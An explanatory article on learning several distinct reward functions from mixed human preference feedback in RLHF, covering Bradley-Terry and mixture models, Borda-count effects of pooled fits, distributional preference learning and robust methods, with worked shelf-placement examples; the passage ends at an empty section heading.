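# Recovering several distinct goals from noisy human feedback

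## What does it mean for human feedback to contain several goals?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains robots and language models on people's judgements of their behaviour. People compare two or more things the system did and mark which they prefer. A learning algorithm then fits a reward function to these judgements, which gives each response or behaviour a score, with higher scores for what people prefer. Further training steers the system towards high-scoring behaviour.

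The usual procedure fits one reward function to all the judgements, which makes sense if everyone who gave feedback wanted the same thing. Often they wanted different things, and the data then come from several unstated reward functions. Each of these functions is a goal, also called a mode of the feedback.

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf has some space, but the household keeps cooked meals there. The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is full, and the robot may knock other fruit off. The bottom shelf has plenty of room, but it holds toys. No shelf is the correct one, so sensible people will rank them differently, and a robot that learns from all these people at once will receive rankings that contradict each other.

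### From comparisons to a reward function

Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that people's demonstrations for robots are often poor, because robots with many joints are hard to steer by hand and people have cognitive limits. Comparisons are more reliable, though each one carries little information. A person can, for example, choose between two options, pick the best of many, or give a full ranking. For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) similarly note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

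*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the approach to large neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per choice. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the same idea to text to produce InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following language models. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all its pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave thirty-six.

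Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and its later formal statement by Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r(A) is the reward of option A, then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

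where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Say that one member of the household, Ana, attaches a reward of 2 to the top shelf, 1 to the middle and 0 to the bottom. She then picks the top shelf over the middle with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and the top over the bottom with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Two equally good options give one half. Adding 10 to all three rewards changes none of these figures, since only the differences enter the formula. Comparisons therefore fix a reward function only up to an added constant.

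Training uses the formula to infer rewards from recorded choices. The algorithm looks for the reward function that makes those choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). Under Ana's rewards, a recorded choice of the top shelf over the middle adds 0.31 to that sum, and the opposite choice adds 1.31. Enough opposite choices in the data will bring the two fitted rewards closer together and eventually swap their order. For a language model, the reward function is itself a large network, usually a pretrained language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

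In the model, people can err, but their errors become rare as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this too generous, because people also make mistakes on easy questions. They assumed a 10% chance that the answer is a coin flip. With this change, Ana's 0.88 falls to 0.84, and the figure can't exceed 0.95 however large the gap in reward.

Rankings need one more step. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices from the top down. The person picks a favourite with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, then picks the next from whatever is left, and so on. For a ranking that runs a₁, a₂, …, aₖ from best to worst,

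P(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ) = the product, for i = 1 to k − 1, of exp(r(aᵢ)) / [exp(r(aᵢ)) + exp(r(aᵢ₊₁)) + … + exp(r(aₖ))].

Ana's three shelves have exponentiated rewards of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. She ranks the top shelf first with probability 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67, and then the middle shelf above the bottom one with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73. The full ranking (top, middle, bottom) has probability 0.49, and the reverse ranking has probability 0.02. With only two options, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

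Both models assume an axiom from the psychologist Duncan Luce, which says that the relative chance of picking one option over another does not depend on the other options available. The axiom is convenient but sometimes false. For example, if the robot gains a second, almost identical way of placing the banana on the top shelf, the model lowers the probability that a person picks the bottom shelf, even though people who preferred the bottom shelf have no reason to change their minds.

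### Where several goals come from

Human feedback contains several goals most obviously when it comes from people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an invented company whose chatbot helps school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the customers are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which seriously harms the minority who need it. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the customer's income in this example. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) formalises the same idea as a population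 of human types, each with its own reward function and all answering by the Bradley-Terry rule.

Annotators with the same goal can still differ in how careful they are. Liu and colleagues review a common way to model this, which multiplies the reward gap by a reliability factor for each annotator. Someone with Ana's rewards and a factor of one half would choose the top shelf over the middle 62% of the time instead of Ana's 73%. The order of the shelves stays the same, and a robot serving this person should do exactly what it does for Ana.

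A single person can also hold several goals. Myers and colleagues give the example of a driver who is usually timid but becomes more aggressive when in a hurry. A person may also teach a robot two different tasks in one afternoon. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that feedback can depend on unrecorded circumstances, such as the day of the week. Sorting the data by annotator therefore doesn't always separate the goals. It keeps a driver's hurried and unhurried feedback together, and it leaves less data for learning each reward function. Labeling the modes by hand is not much better, because the boundary between timid and aggressive driving is unclear.

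Feedback can contain several goals even when everyone works from one written standard, because a standard usually has several criteria and these can conflict. InstructGPT's annotators were asked to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked for something dangerous, they had to rank one criterion above another. The developers told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Pooling the two sets of judgements would put two goals in the data, even though both came from one team under nominally one standard. The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but that figure alone can't show how much of the disagreement came from mistakes and how much from different priorities.

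The AI company Anthropic separated two goals in its 2022 dataset of dialogues. One group of comparisons concerned helpfulness. For the other, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and then marked the more harmful of two. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set the values of their models, found no guidance in the accompanying paper on which objective should take priority when they conflict; the developers re-weighted the two afterwards. If someone merges the comparisons and removes the labels showing which group each came from, the criterion behind each choice becomes hidden context. Researchers can use the dataset to test methods that work without the labels, because the true criterion is on record.

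According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators who share values may still answer differently because words such as "helpful" and "harmless" allow several readings. For example, if two people are told to put the banana "where it belongs", one might think of the fruit shelf and the other of any shelf with food on it. A method that recovered two modes from their answers would be statistically correct, but the modes would be two readings of an instruction. The paper proposes concrete rubrics with examples, which might remove one of the modes.

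### The mixture model

All these cases share one mathematical description. Before each answer, chance picks a mode. The person then answers by the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce rule, using that mode's reward function. With M modes, reward functions r₁ to r_M and mixing shares α₁ to α_M, which are positive and sum to 1,

P(answer | question) = α₁ · P(answer | question, r₁) + … + α_M · P(answer | question, r_M).

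Myers and colleagues use this mixture with rankings and assume that each reward function is a weighted sum of known features of the robot's movement: which shelf it aims for, how fast it moves, where it grips the banana, and whether anything falls. Under this assumption, two people can agree about everything that happened and differ only in how they weight these features. For example, one may strongly object to falling fruit, while the other objects to a banana among the toys.

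Suppose Ben also gives feedback. He dislikes having the banana near cooked meals, so his rewards are 0 for the top shelf, 1 for the middle and 2 for the bottom. Ana supplies 60% of the answers and Ben 40%. The ranking (top, middle, bottom) has probability 0.486 under Ana's rewards and 0.024 under Ben's, so its probability in the mixed data is 0.6 × 0.486 + 0.4 × 0.024 = 0.30. The probability of choosing top over bottom is 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.58. Ana and Ben each have a clear preference between those two shelves, but their pooled answers look like those of one person who barely cares. A single reward function fitted to all the answers averages over their preferences.

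The same arithmetic gives the probability that a particular person gave an answer. If the answer is the ranking (top, middle, bottom), Ana accounts for 0.29 of its 0.30 probability, so the probability that she gave it is 0.97. If the answer is only a choice of the top shelf over the middle, that probability is 0.80. A single answer often leaves real doubt about who gave it, even for someone who knows both reward functions exactly.

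A learner does not know them. Four things are missing at once:

- the reward function of each mode
- the mixing shares
- which mode produced each answer
- how many modes there are

The first two only add parameters. Myers and colleagues describe the banana task with 13 features, so one mode has 13 weights, and two modes have 26 weights plus one free share. The origin of the answers is harder to recover, because thirty rankings can be assigned to two modes in 2³⁰ ways, about a billion. Estimating the rewards and assigning the answers also depend on each other. We could fit Ana's rewards by the ordinary method if we knew which answers were hers, and we could make a fair guess at which answers were hers if we knew her rewards. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

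Researchers commonly fix the number of modes beforehand. Myers and colleagues assume they know it. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) set it by hand in *MiCRo*, which applies a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to language-model feedback.

*MiCRo* does relax another assumption of the basic mixture, that the shares are the same for every question, as if Ana always had a 60% chance of being the one to answer. It lets the shares depend on the prompt. That seems more realistic for a written standard with several criteria, since harm will rarely matter for a recipe request but often will for a question about poisons. The learner must then estimate a function from prompts to shares instead of a few fixed numbers.

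### Recovering goals and acting on them

Even if the learner recovers both Ana's and Ben's rewards, where the robot puts the banana depends on how it uses them. If it maximises the average reward, weighted by Ana's and Ben's shares, it chooses the top shelf, because the shelves score 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 from top to bottom. If it maximises the reward of whoever fares worse, it chooses the overcrowded fruit shelf in the middle, which gives both of them 1, while the top and bottom shelves each leave someone with 0. If it can tell who is asking, it uses the top shelf for Ana and the bottom shelf for Ben.

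Liu and colleagues list much the same options (an average, a subgroup's utility, a personalised utility, a robust aggregate) and regard the choice of target as the central difficulty, ahead of fitting a richer model. Fitting a single reward function does not avoid this choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons yield a score that reflects a particular aggregation rule rather than a neutral human preference. That rule depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and on the model and loss function they used. Recovering the modes first at least makes the choice of target explicit.

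Feedback of this kind cannot make the choice, because no amount of it determines how much Ana's annoyance weighs against Ben's. In the banana example, the case for the middle shelf compares Ana's 0 with Ben's 0, but feedback from comparisons fixes each person's rewards only up to an added constant. If we add 5 to all of Ben's rewards, every answer he might give keeps its probability, but the best shelf for the worse-off person is now the top one. That change doesn't affect which shelf has the highest average reward, but the average gives more weight to people who answer more consistently, because their fitted rewards have wider gaps.

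## What does a single reward model learn from mixed feedback?

Suppose a developer fits one Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons, 60% from Ana and 40% from Ben. If every pair of shelves comes up equally often, the fitted reward for the top shelf is 0.33 higher than for the bottom shelf, whereas the gap is 2 for Ana and −2 for Ben. The model's ranking of the shelves is still sensible, since averaging the two people's rewards gives the same ranking. With other preferences, a single model can rank first an option that would win neither a majority vote nor a comparison of average rewards.

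### A fit to average win rates

Suppose people give feedback on three answers to one prompt, A, B and C. 60% of them prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. Nobody makes mistakes. These preferences give the following win rates.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

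If the three pairs are equally common and comparisons are unlimited, the fitted rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B gets the highest reward, though 60% of people prefer A to B.

The reason lies in where the fitting stops. The best value of r(A) is the one at which

σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)) = P(A over B) + P(A over C),

so the win rates that the model predicts for A have the same total as the real ones. The same holds for B and C. Nothing forces the individual rates to be right. Here the model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time, when both figures should be 60%, and that B beats C 82% of the time instead of always. All three predictions are off by about 18 percentage points, yet every average is exact.

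An option's average win rate is essentially its Borda count, the score used in a voting rule associated with the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a single Bradley-Terry fit orders options by their Borda counts, whatever hidden context influenced the answers. This follows in one step from the stopping condition above. If we count an option compared with itself as a tie, the same increasing function turns every option's reward into its average win rate, so a higher win rate means a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the stopping condition back to Zermelo.

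The result requires unlimited data and a model that can give every option its own reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that all pairs are equally common. The proof by Halpern and colleagues lets some options come up more often than others, in which case wins against common options count for more. The result also requires a finite best fit. If one option won every comparison, its reward would grow without limit, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which leaves the order intact.

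Actual reward models don't meet the first two conditions. They share parameters across prompts and answers and are trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so they can rank answers differently from the Borda count. But in a small synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned rewards closely followed the Borda counts.

### How data collection picks the winner

C is nobody's favourite, but how often it appears determines whether the fitted model puts A or B first, because B's lead comes from beating C every time. If developers draw the answers for each comparison at random, the model puts B first when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws and A first when C makes up less, even though people's opinions of A and B are the same in both cases.

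For language models, a model usually generates the answers to be compared, and it may produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda rule has a known weakness of being sensitive to such near-duplicates, and Bradley-Terry fitting may share it. In the example, adding enough paraphrases of C would move B ahead of A.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated rewards for the answer options from the responses, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. Varying these frequencies could change the Borda order in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. Respondents never compared two options, so the results show that real disagreement is enough to produce the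 effect, but not how common the effect is in chatbot training data.

Developers often collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which can also change the winner. In our example, A would beat both B and C every time in the filtered data, and the fitted order would become A, B, C. Halpern and colleagues identify this method as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

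People who understand the procedure can exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If all of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would come first. A would still come first if just over a third of them did this. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a well-known property of the Borda count.

### Is B a fair compromise?

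The choice of B is defensible because B is the first choice of 40% of people and the second choice of everyone else, while A is the last choice of 40%. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broad acceptability and tends to select answers that no group strongly objects to. If a chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, such an answer may well be better than one that pleases 60% of people and is the last choice of the rest.

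But broadly acceptable answers can also be bland. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups who judge summaries. The first gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, yet medium summaries have the highest Borda count. The margin is tiny, with an average win rate of 0.503 for medium summaries and 0.498 for each of the others, but Halpern and colleagues note that later training can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in what a language model writes.

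Whether B is the better choice depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60% who prefer A each gain g from getting A instead of B, and the other 40% each lose h. A then has the higher average reward if 0.6g is greater than 0.4h, so B is better on average only if h is more than 1.5 times g.

The Borda count ignores these amounts. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when people choose without error, it averages an option's percentile in each person's ranking. A strong preference and a weak one therefore count the same if they move an option past the same number of other options. In their Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has the higher average reward but the lower Borda count. They also acknowledge that a rule that accounts for the strength of preferences can end up catering to whoever has the most extreme ones.

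The two rules can also disagree when one option wins a majority against every other. In another example from the paper, option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, option b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. Option a has the highest average reward (6, compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c) and wins a majority against both, but a single Bradley-Terry fit ranks b first.

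The two rules agree, except under some unusual distributions, if people's deviations from the average reward are independent and identically distributed across options. Ordinary carelessness may roughly meet these conditions. Feedback with several goals usually doesn't, because some options are far more divisive than others and people who share a goal deviate in similar ways.

### A good pooled fit can be wrong about everyone

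A single fit gets more than the order of the options wrong. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, simulated two groups with opposed preferences over five attributes. When the conflict was strong, the fitted weights on the attributes were close to zero. The model's mean squared error was 0.008 on the aggregate data, but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. In a second simulation, the ratio of within-group error to aggregate error grew from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups diverged.

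We can see why with two equally large groups with exactly opposed preferences. If members of one group pick an answer with probability 0.75, members of the other pick it with probability 0.25, and the pooled rate is 0.5. A model with zero weights predicts 0.5 for every pair, so it matches the pooled rate exactly but has a squared error of 0.0625 within each group, about what the simulation found. So fairly moderate disagreement is enough to produce errors of this size.

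Such a model can have low aggregate error and still predict individual answers poorly. If it always predicts 0.5, it does no better than a coin flip, and a developer would notice its poor accuracy. But the developer could not tell from a pooled rate of 0.5 whether the annotators are indifferent or divided. According to the position paper, no amount of pooled pairwise data would settle this, though richer answers such as rankings may do better. The paper asks researchers to disclose what they assume about the groups.

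### One policy for everyone

Sometimes a developer can't or doesn't want to serve each group separately. Shirali and colleagues ask what a single policy, the rule by which a system chooses its answers, should then maximise. Comparisons can't determine what constant to add to each type's rewards, so the target should rank answers the same way whatever the constants are. They prove that, under weak conditions, the only way to combine the types' rewards for an answer that meets this requirement is a weighted sum. Maximising the reward of whoever fares worse doesn't meet it, as Ana and Ben's middle shelf showed. If everyone gets equal weight, the weighted sum is the average reward.

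This argument is based on what comparisons can determine, so people could still reject the average as unfair. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The Borda count also ranks answers in the same order when we add constants to the rewards, but their theorem doesn't cover it because an answer's Borda score depends on the rewards of other answers.

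Even if everyone accepts the average as the target, anonymous comparisons can't reveal it. With Ana's and Ben's original rewards, the top shelf wins 57.6% of its pooled comparisons with the bottom shelf and is better by 0.4 on average. If Ana's gap between the two shelves were instead 3.1 and Ben's −5.3, the top shelf would still win 57.6% of comparisons, but the average gap would be −0.26, making the bottom shelf better. A learner that receives only anonymous answers to this question gets the same data in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an impossibility result of this kind for people who choose without error, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous choice rule, including Bradley-Terry.

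Skipping the reward model doesn't help. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Shirali and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, DPO most raises the probability of the answers with the highest Borda counts.

They also show that it helps to know that two answers came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is. If a random person compares the top and bottom shelves twice, independently, they pick the top shelf both times in 47% of cases when the gaps are 2 and −2, and in 55% when the gaps are 3.1 and −5.3. If everyone had the same slight preference for the top shelf, the figure would be only 33%. Paired answers therefore give information about how much people differ, which the pooled rate doesn't show. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, because a model trained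 on pairs of different questions can estimate what the repeated answers would be.

Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. If m is the average reward gap between two answers and V is the variance of that gap across people, then

pooled win rate ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. The correction is approximate and can overshoot when people differ a lot. For Ana and Ben's original gaps, the formula gives 59.9% without the second term and 50.8% with it, while the true rate is 57.6%.

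One simulation had three types of people, whose favourite answers lay at −10, 0 and 10 on a circular scale. The average reward was highest near −10 and 10. Ordinary DPO favoured answers near 0, while the corrected version of DPO favoured the answers with the highest average reward.

Richer data allow an exact method. Suppose one person of each type judges every pair, and the learner keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that everyone picks y over z, rather than everyone picking z over y, are

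exp(gap for type 1) × exp(gap for type 2) × … = exp(sum of the gaps).

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the unanimous pairs therefore gives the sum of the types' rewards, and dividing that sum by the number of types gives their average.

The drawback is that most of the data may be wasted. If Ana and Ben each compared the top and bottom shelves, they would disagree 79% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for any loss function that trains the policy directly, depends on each pair only through the policy's probabilities, and yields the best policy given enough data.

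They tested the method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, using three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed in 93.9%. The figures for DPO were 67.4% and 71.7%. But they got the unanimous labels by redrawing the votes on each pair until all three types agreed, and the comparison leaves out the discarded votes.

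They recommend instead fitting a separate reward function for each type of annotator, averaging these functions, and relabeling the comparisons with the result. This wastes no data, but it requires knowing each annotator's type or inferring it from their answers.

### Detecting hidden context

A developer with only anonymous comparisons can at least look for signs that a single reward per option is inadequate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) for this purpose in 2023. It gives each option a distribution of rewards instead of one number. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

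P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

In the three-answer example, we can give A a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 10, and give B and C means of 0 and −0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A then beats B 59% of the time and C 61% of the time, and B almost always beats C. These figures are close to the true ones, which the single-reward model missed by 18 points. A's wide distribution shows that people disagree about it.

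To measure the effect across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues define

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²).

A low r² means that much of the variation in reward comes from something other than the option itself. On Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined.

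In the original dataset, the prompts showed which criterion applied, so a reward model could use one criterion for harmful requests and the other for the rest. To get a clearer test, the researchers had GPT-3.5, a language model, relabel half of the data by the other criterion. Separate goals therefore do less damage when the prompt shows which goal applies.

Developers can use the same distributions to make a system more cautious by scoring each answer by a low percentile of its distribution instead of its mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful output. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. Scoring by the first percentile of a DPL model reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. But the rule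 penalises any answer people disagree about, even a harmless one. In the three-answer example, it would rank A last, behind C, although 60% of people like A best and everyone prefers B to C.

In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop DPL, describes detection as its main use. High variance is a reason for developers to look at their data more carefully, but it doesn't identify the cause, because careless answers widen the distributions just as a second goal does. DPL's r² was well below 1 even on the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, where everyone was supposed to apply a single criterion. DPL also draws the rewards of two options independently, so it can't represent that the people who like one shelf are the people who dislike another, and it can't recover Ana's and Ben's separate preferences.

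## How can a second goal be told apart from noise?

Two equally large groups with opposite preferences can produce the same pooled rate of 50% as indifferent people. This happens on every pair, however strongly the groups feel. If one group has the reward function r, the other has −r, and d is the gap in r between two options A and B, the pooled answers follow

P(A over B) = ½ · σ(d) + ½ · σ(−d) = ½,

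because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). The gap cancels. If each of n answers comes from a different, randomly selected person, any particular sequence of answers has probability ½ⁿ in both populations, so no statistical test on such data can tell them apart.

An uneven split looks like hesitation. Say 70% of people always pick A over B and 30% always pick B. A single hesitant person would produce the same answers if σ(d) = 0.7, which means

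d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

That is a mild preference, weaker than Ana's for the top shelf over the middle one, though everyone in this population is certain.

A third option seems to help. Let 70% of people rank the options A, B, C and 30% rank them C, B, A, all without error. The majority's favourite then wins 70% of the time in every pair. A hesitant person with a gap of 0.85 between A and B and another 0.85 between B and C would have a gap of 1.69 between A and C, and would pick A over C 84% of the time. So the data no longer fit one Bradley-Terry person. But they do fit one person who prefers A to B to C and gives the wrong answer to 30% of questions, easy or hard. More generally, if a minority with share ε has exactly the opposite rewards to everyone else,

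P(A over B) = (1 − ε) · σ(d) + ε · σ(−d),

and this is also the formula for a single group in which a random fraction ε of the answers has been flipped. The allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for careless answers, a 10% chance of a coin flip, corresponds to ε = 0.05. It would fit an opposed minority of 5% equally well.

### Methods that treat disagreement as error

Research on robust reward learning usually assumes one true reward function and some wrong answers. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced a method called R³M, which gives the i-th comparison its own correction δᵢ:

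P(winner over loser) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δᵢ).

A large correction makes a surprising answer probable without any change to the rewards. Since free corrections could explain any data at all, training adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ| for each one, which keeps most of them at zero. For given rewards, the best correction is

δᵢ = max{ln(1/λ − 1) − [r(winner) − r(loser)], 0}.

With λ = 0.1, the logarithm is 2.2. If the winner already leads by more than 2.2, the comparison needs no correction. Otherwise, the correction raises the gap to 2.2. R³M therefore caps each answer's influence on the reward gap at λ. In ordinary fitting, that influence is 1 − σ(gap), which approaches 1 when the model predicts the answer badly.

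In simulated robot tasks, R³M did better on average than ordinary fitting in 26 of 27 combinations of task, type of noise and noise level, though the results often overlapped between runs. Bukharin and colleagues also applied a DPO version to unaltered human data. On Anthropic's dialogues, the resulting model beat its starting point in 64.1% of cases, against 59.9% for ordinary DPO. The method corrected about 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of those in a summarization dataset. Bukharin and colleagues think most of the corrected comparisons were mislabeled, partly because Claude 3, a language model, agreed with those labels less often. But Claude 3 would also disagree more often with sincere answers from people whose priorities differ from its own.

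Such estimates also depend heavily on the method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise in Anthropic's dataset at 39%. That dataset covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, so some of the apparent noise may be preferences that fit one goal but look wrong when judged by the other.

To see what R³M does to a coherent minority, suppose 80% of people always pick A over B and 20% always pick B. An ordinary fit gives a gap of ln 4 = 1.39, which correctly predicts that A wins 80% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the minority's answers each pull with the maximum force of 0.1, and the fit settles where

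0.8 · (1 − σ(d)) = 0.2 · 0.1.

This gives d = 3.66, so the fitted model now predicts that A wins σ(d) = 97.5% of the time. Every minority answer has a correction of 5.9 and no majority answer has any, so the corrections separate the two groups perfectly. But under the method's assumptions, all the minority's answers are corrupt. If the groups are equal in size, any gap between −2.2 and 2.2 fits equally well, and the method has no basis for favoring either group.

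The theory behind R³M excludes such a minority by assumption. It bounds the error in the rewards by the usual sampling error plus a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of corrupted answers among n comparisons. That term shrinks to zero only if s grows more slowly than n, but a 20% minority supplies 20% of the answers however many people the developer asks. The theorem also sets the penalty so high (λ = 1 in the units used here) that all the corrections are zero and the method reduces to an ordinary fit, so any evidence for the corrections has to come from the experiments.

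The method in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards reward functions instead of correcting answers. It starts with a large space of candidate reward functions, and a person compares pairs of robot movements in batches, usually of ten. A candidate gets one vote for each answer it matches. If candidates needed all ten votes, a single false answer would permanently eliminate the true reward function. The method therefore sets a tolerance γ and keeps every candidate with at least (1 − γ) · 10 votes, rounded down. With γ = 0.2, a candidate needs eight votes, so the true reward function survives as long as no batch has more than two false answers.

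With 30% false answers, a simulated walking robot trained this way scored 417, compared with 277 for a standard method and 473 for a robot that used the true reward. With no false answers, this method scored 459 and the standard one 444. In these experiments, the tolerance equaled the actual rate of false answers, which a developer wouldn't know. Guessing too high seems to do little harm. When 20% of answers were false, a tolerance of 30% worked about as well as the correct one, while a tolerance of zero did much worse.

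Suppose 20% of the answers come from a minority, and the two groups disagree on all ten questions in a batch. If two of the answers are the minority's, its reward function gets two votes and is eliminated after one batch. If the groups agree on most questions, the minority's reward function can survive for a while. But Xie and colleagues select questions on which the surviving candidates disagree, so later batches will concentrate on the contested questions and eliminate it.

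The majority's reward function can also be rejected. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of coming from the minority, 32% of batches will contain three or more minority answers. With a tolerance of 20%, the majority's reward function then has only a 2% chance of passing ten batches of contested questions. The tolerance has to be well above the minority's share, or the batches much larger.

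Both methods are reasonable when the disagreement is error. If it comes from a second goal, they give a cleaner estimate of the majority's reward function but lose the minority's. List-decodable learning would instead return a short list of candidate reward functions that could include both.

### People who share a goal but differ in reliability

A reliability factor for each annotator accounts for some people being more careful than others, but Liu and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that this factor is the same in all contexts. The same person might judge recipes carefully and legal advice carelessly.

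Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let reliability depend on what the developer knows about the annotator, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. If x stands for this information, then

P(A over B) = σ(s(x) · [r(A) − r(B)]),

where r is a reward function that everyone shares and s is a separate scale function. Answers depend only on the product of the two. Doubling s and halving r changes nothing, and neither does reversing the sign of both. The sign matters more, because reversing it turns reliable people who want r into people who want −r and answer backwards.

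To keep the two functions distinguishable, the model writes the scale as

s(x) = ψ₀(x) + w₁ψ₁(x) + w₂ψ₂(x) + …,

where the ψ's are known features of the annotator and the w's are weights to estimate. The first feature has a fixed weight of 1 and must not be zero for everyone. Multiplying s by any constant would change that weight, so the unit and the sign are now fixed, provided no combination of the other features can reproduce ψ₀. The developer's choice of ψ₀ thus settles in advance what the answers alone could not.

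The paper fitted this model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The estimated scale was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models than for the baseline familiarity group. These people may have been more careful, but the model has only one reward function, so a group will also tend to get a higher scale if its goal is closer to that function.

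In the extreme case of Ana and Ben, each of Ben's reward gaps is Ana's with the sign reversed, so Ana's reward function with a scale of 1 for her and −1 for him reproduces all their answers exactly. The paper interprets a zero or negative scale as a sign of a non-expert or an adversary, but Ben is neither. If the developer had chosen ψ₀ so that Ben's scale came out positive, Ana would look like the adversary.

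If we rule out negative scales, people who share a goal but differ in reliability have log-odds that are constant multiples of each other's. Ana's log-odds are 1 for top over middle, 1 for middle over bottom and 2 for top over bottom. Someone with the same goal who is half as reliable has log-odds of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Someone with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for top, middle and bottom has log-odds of −1, 2 and 1, which are not a multiple of Ana's.

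### Wrong assumptions about annotators

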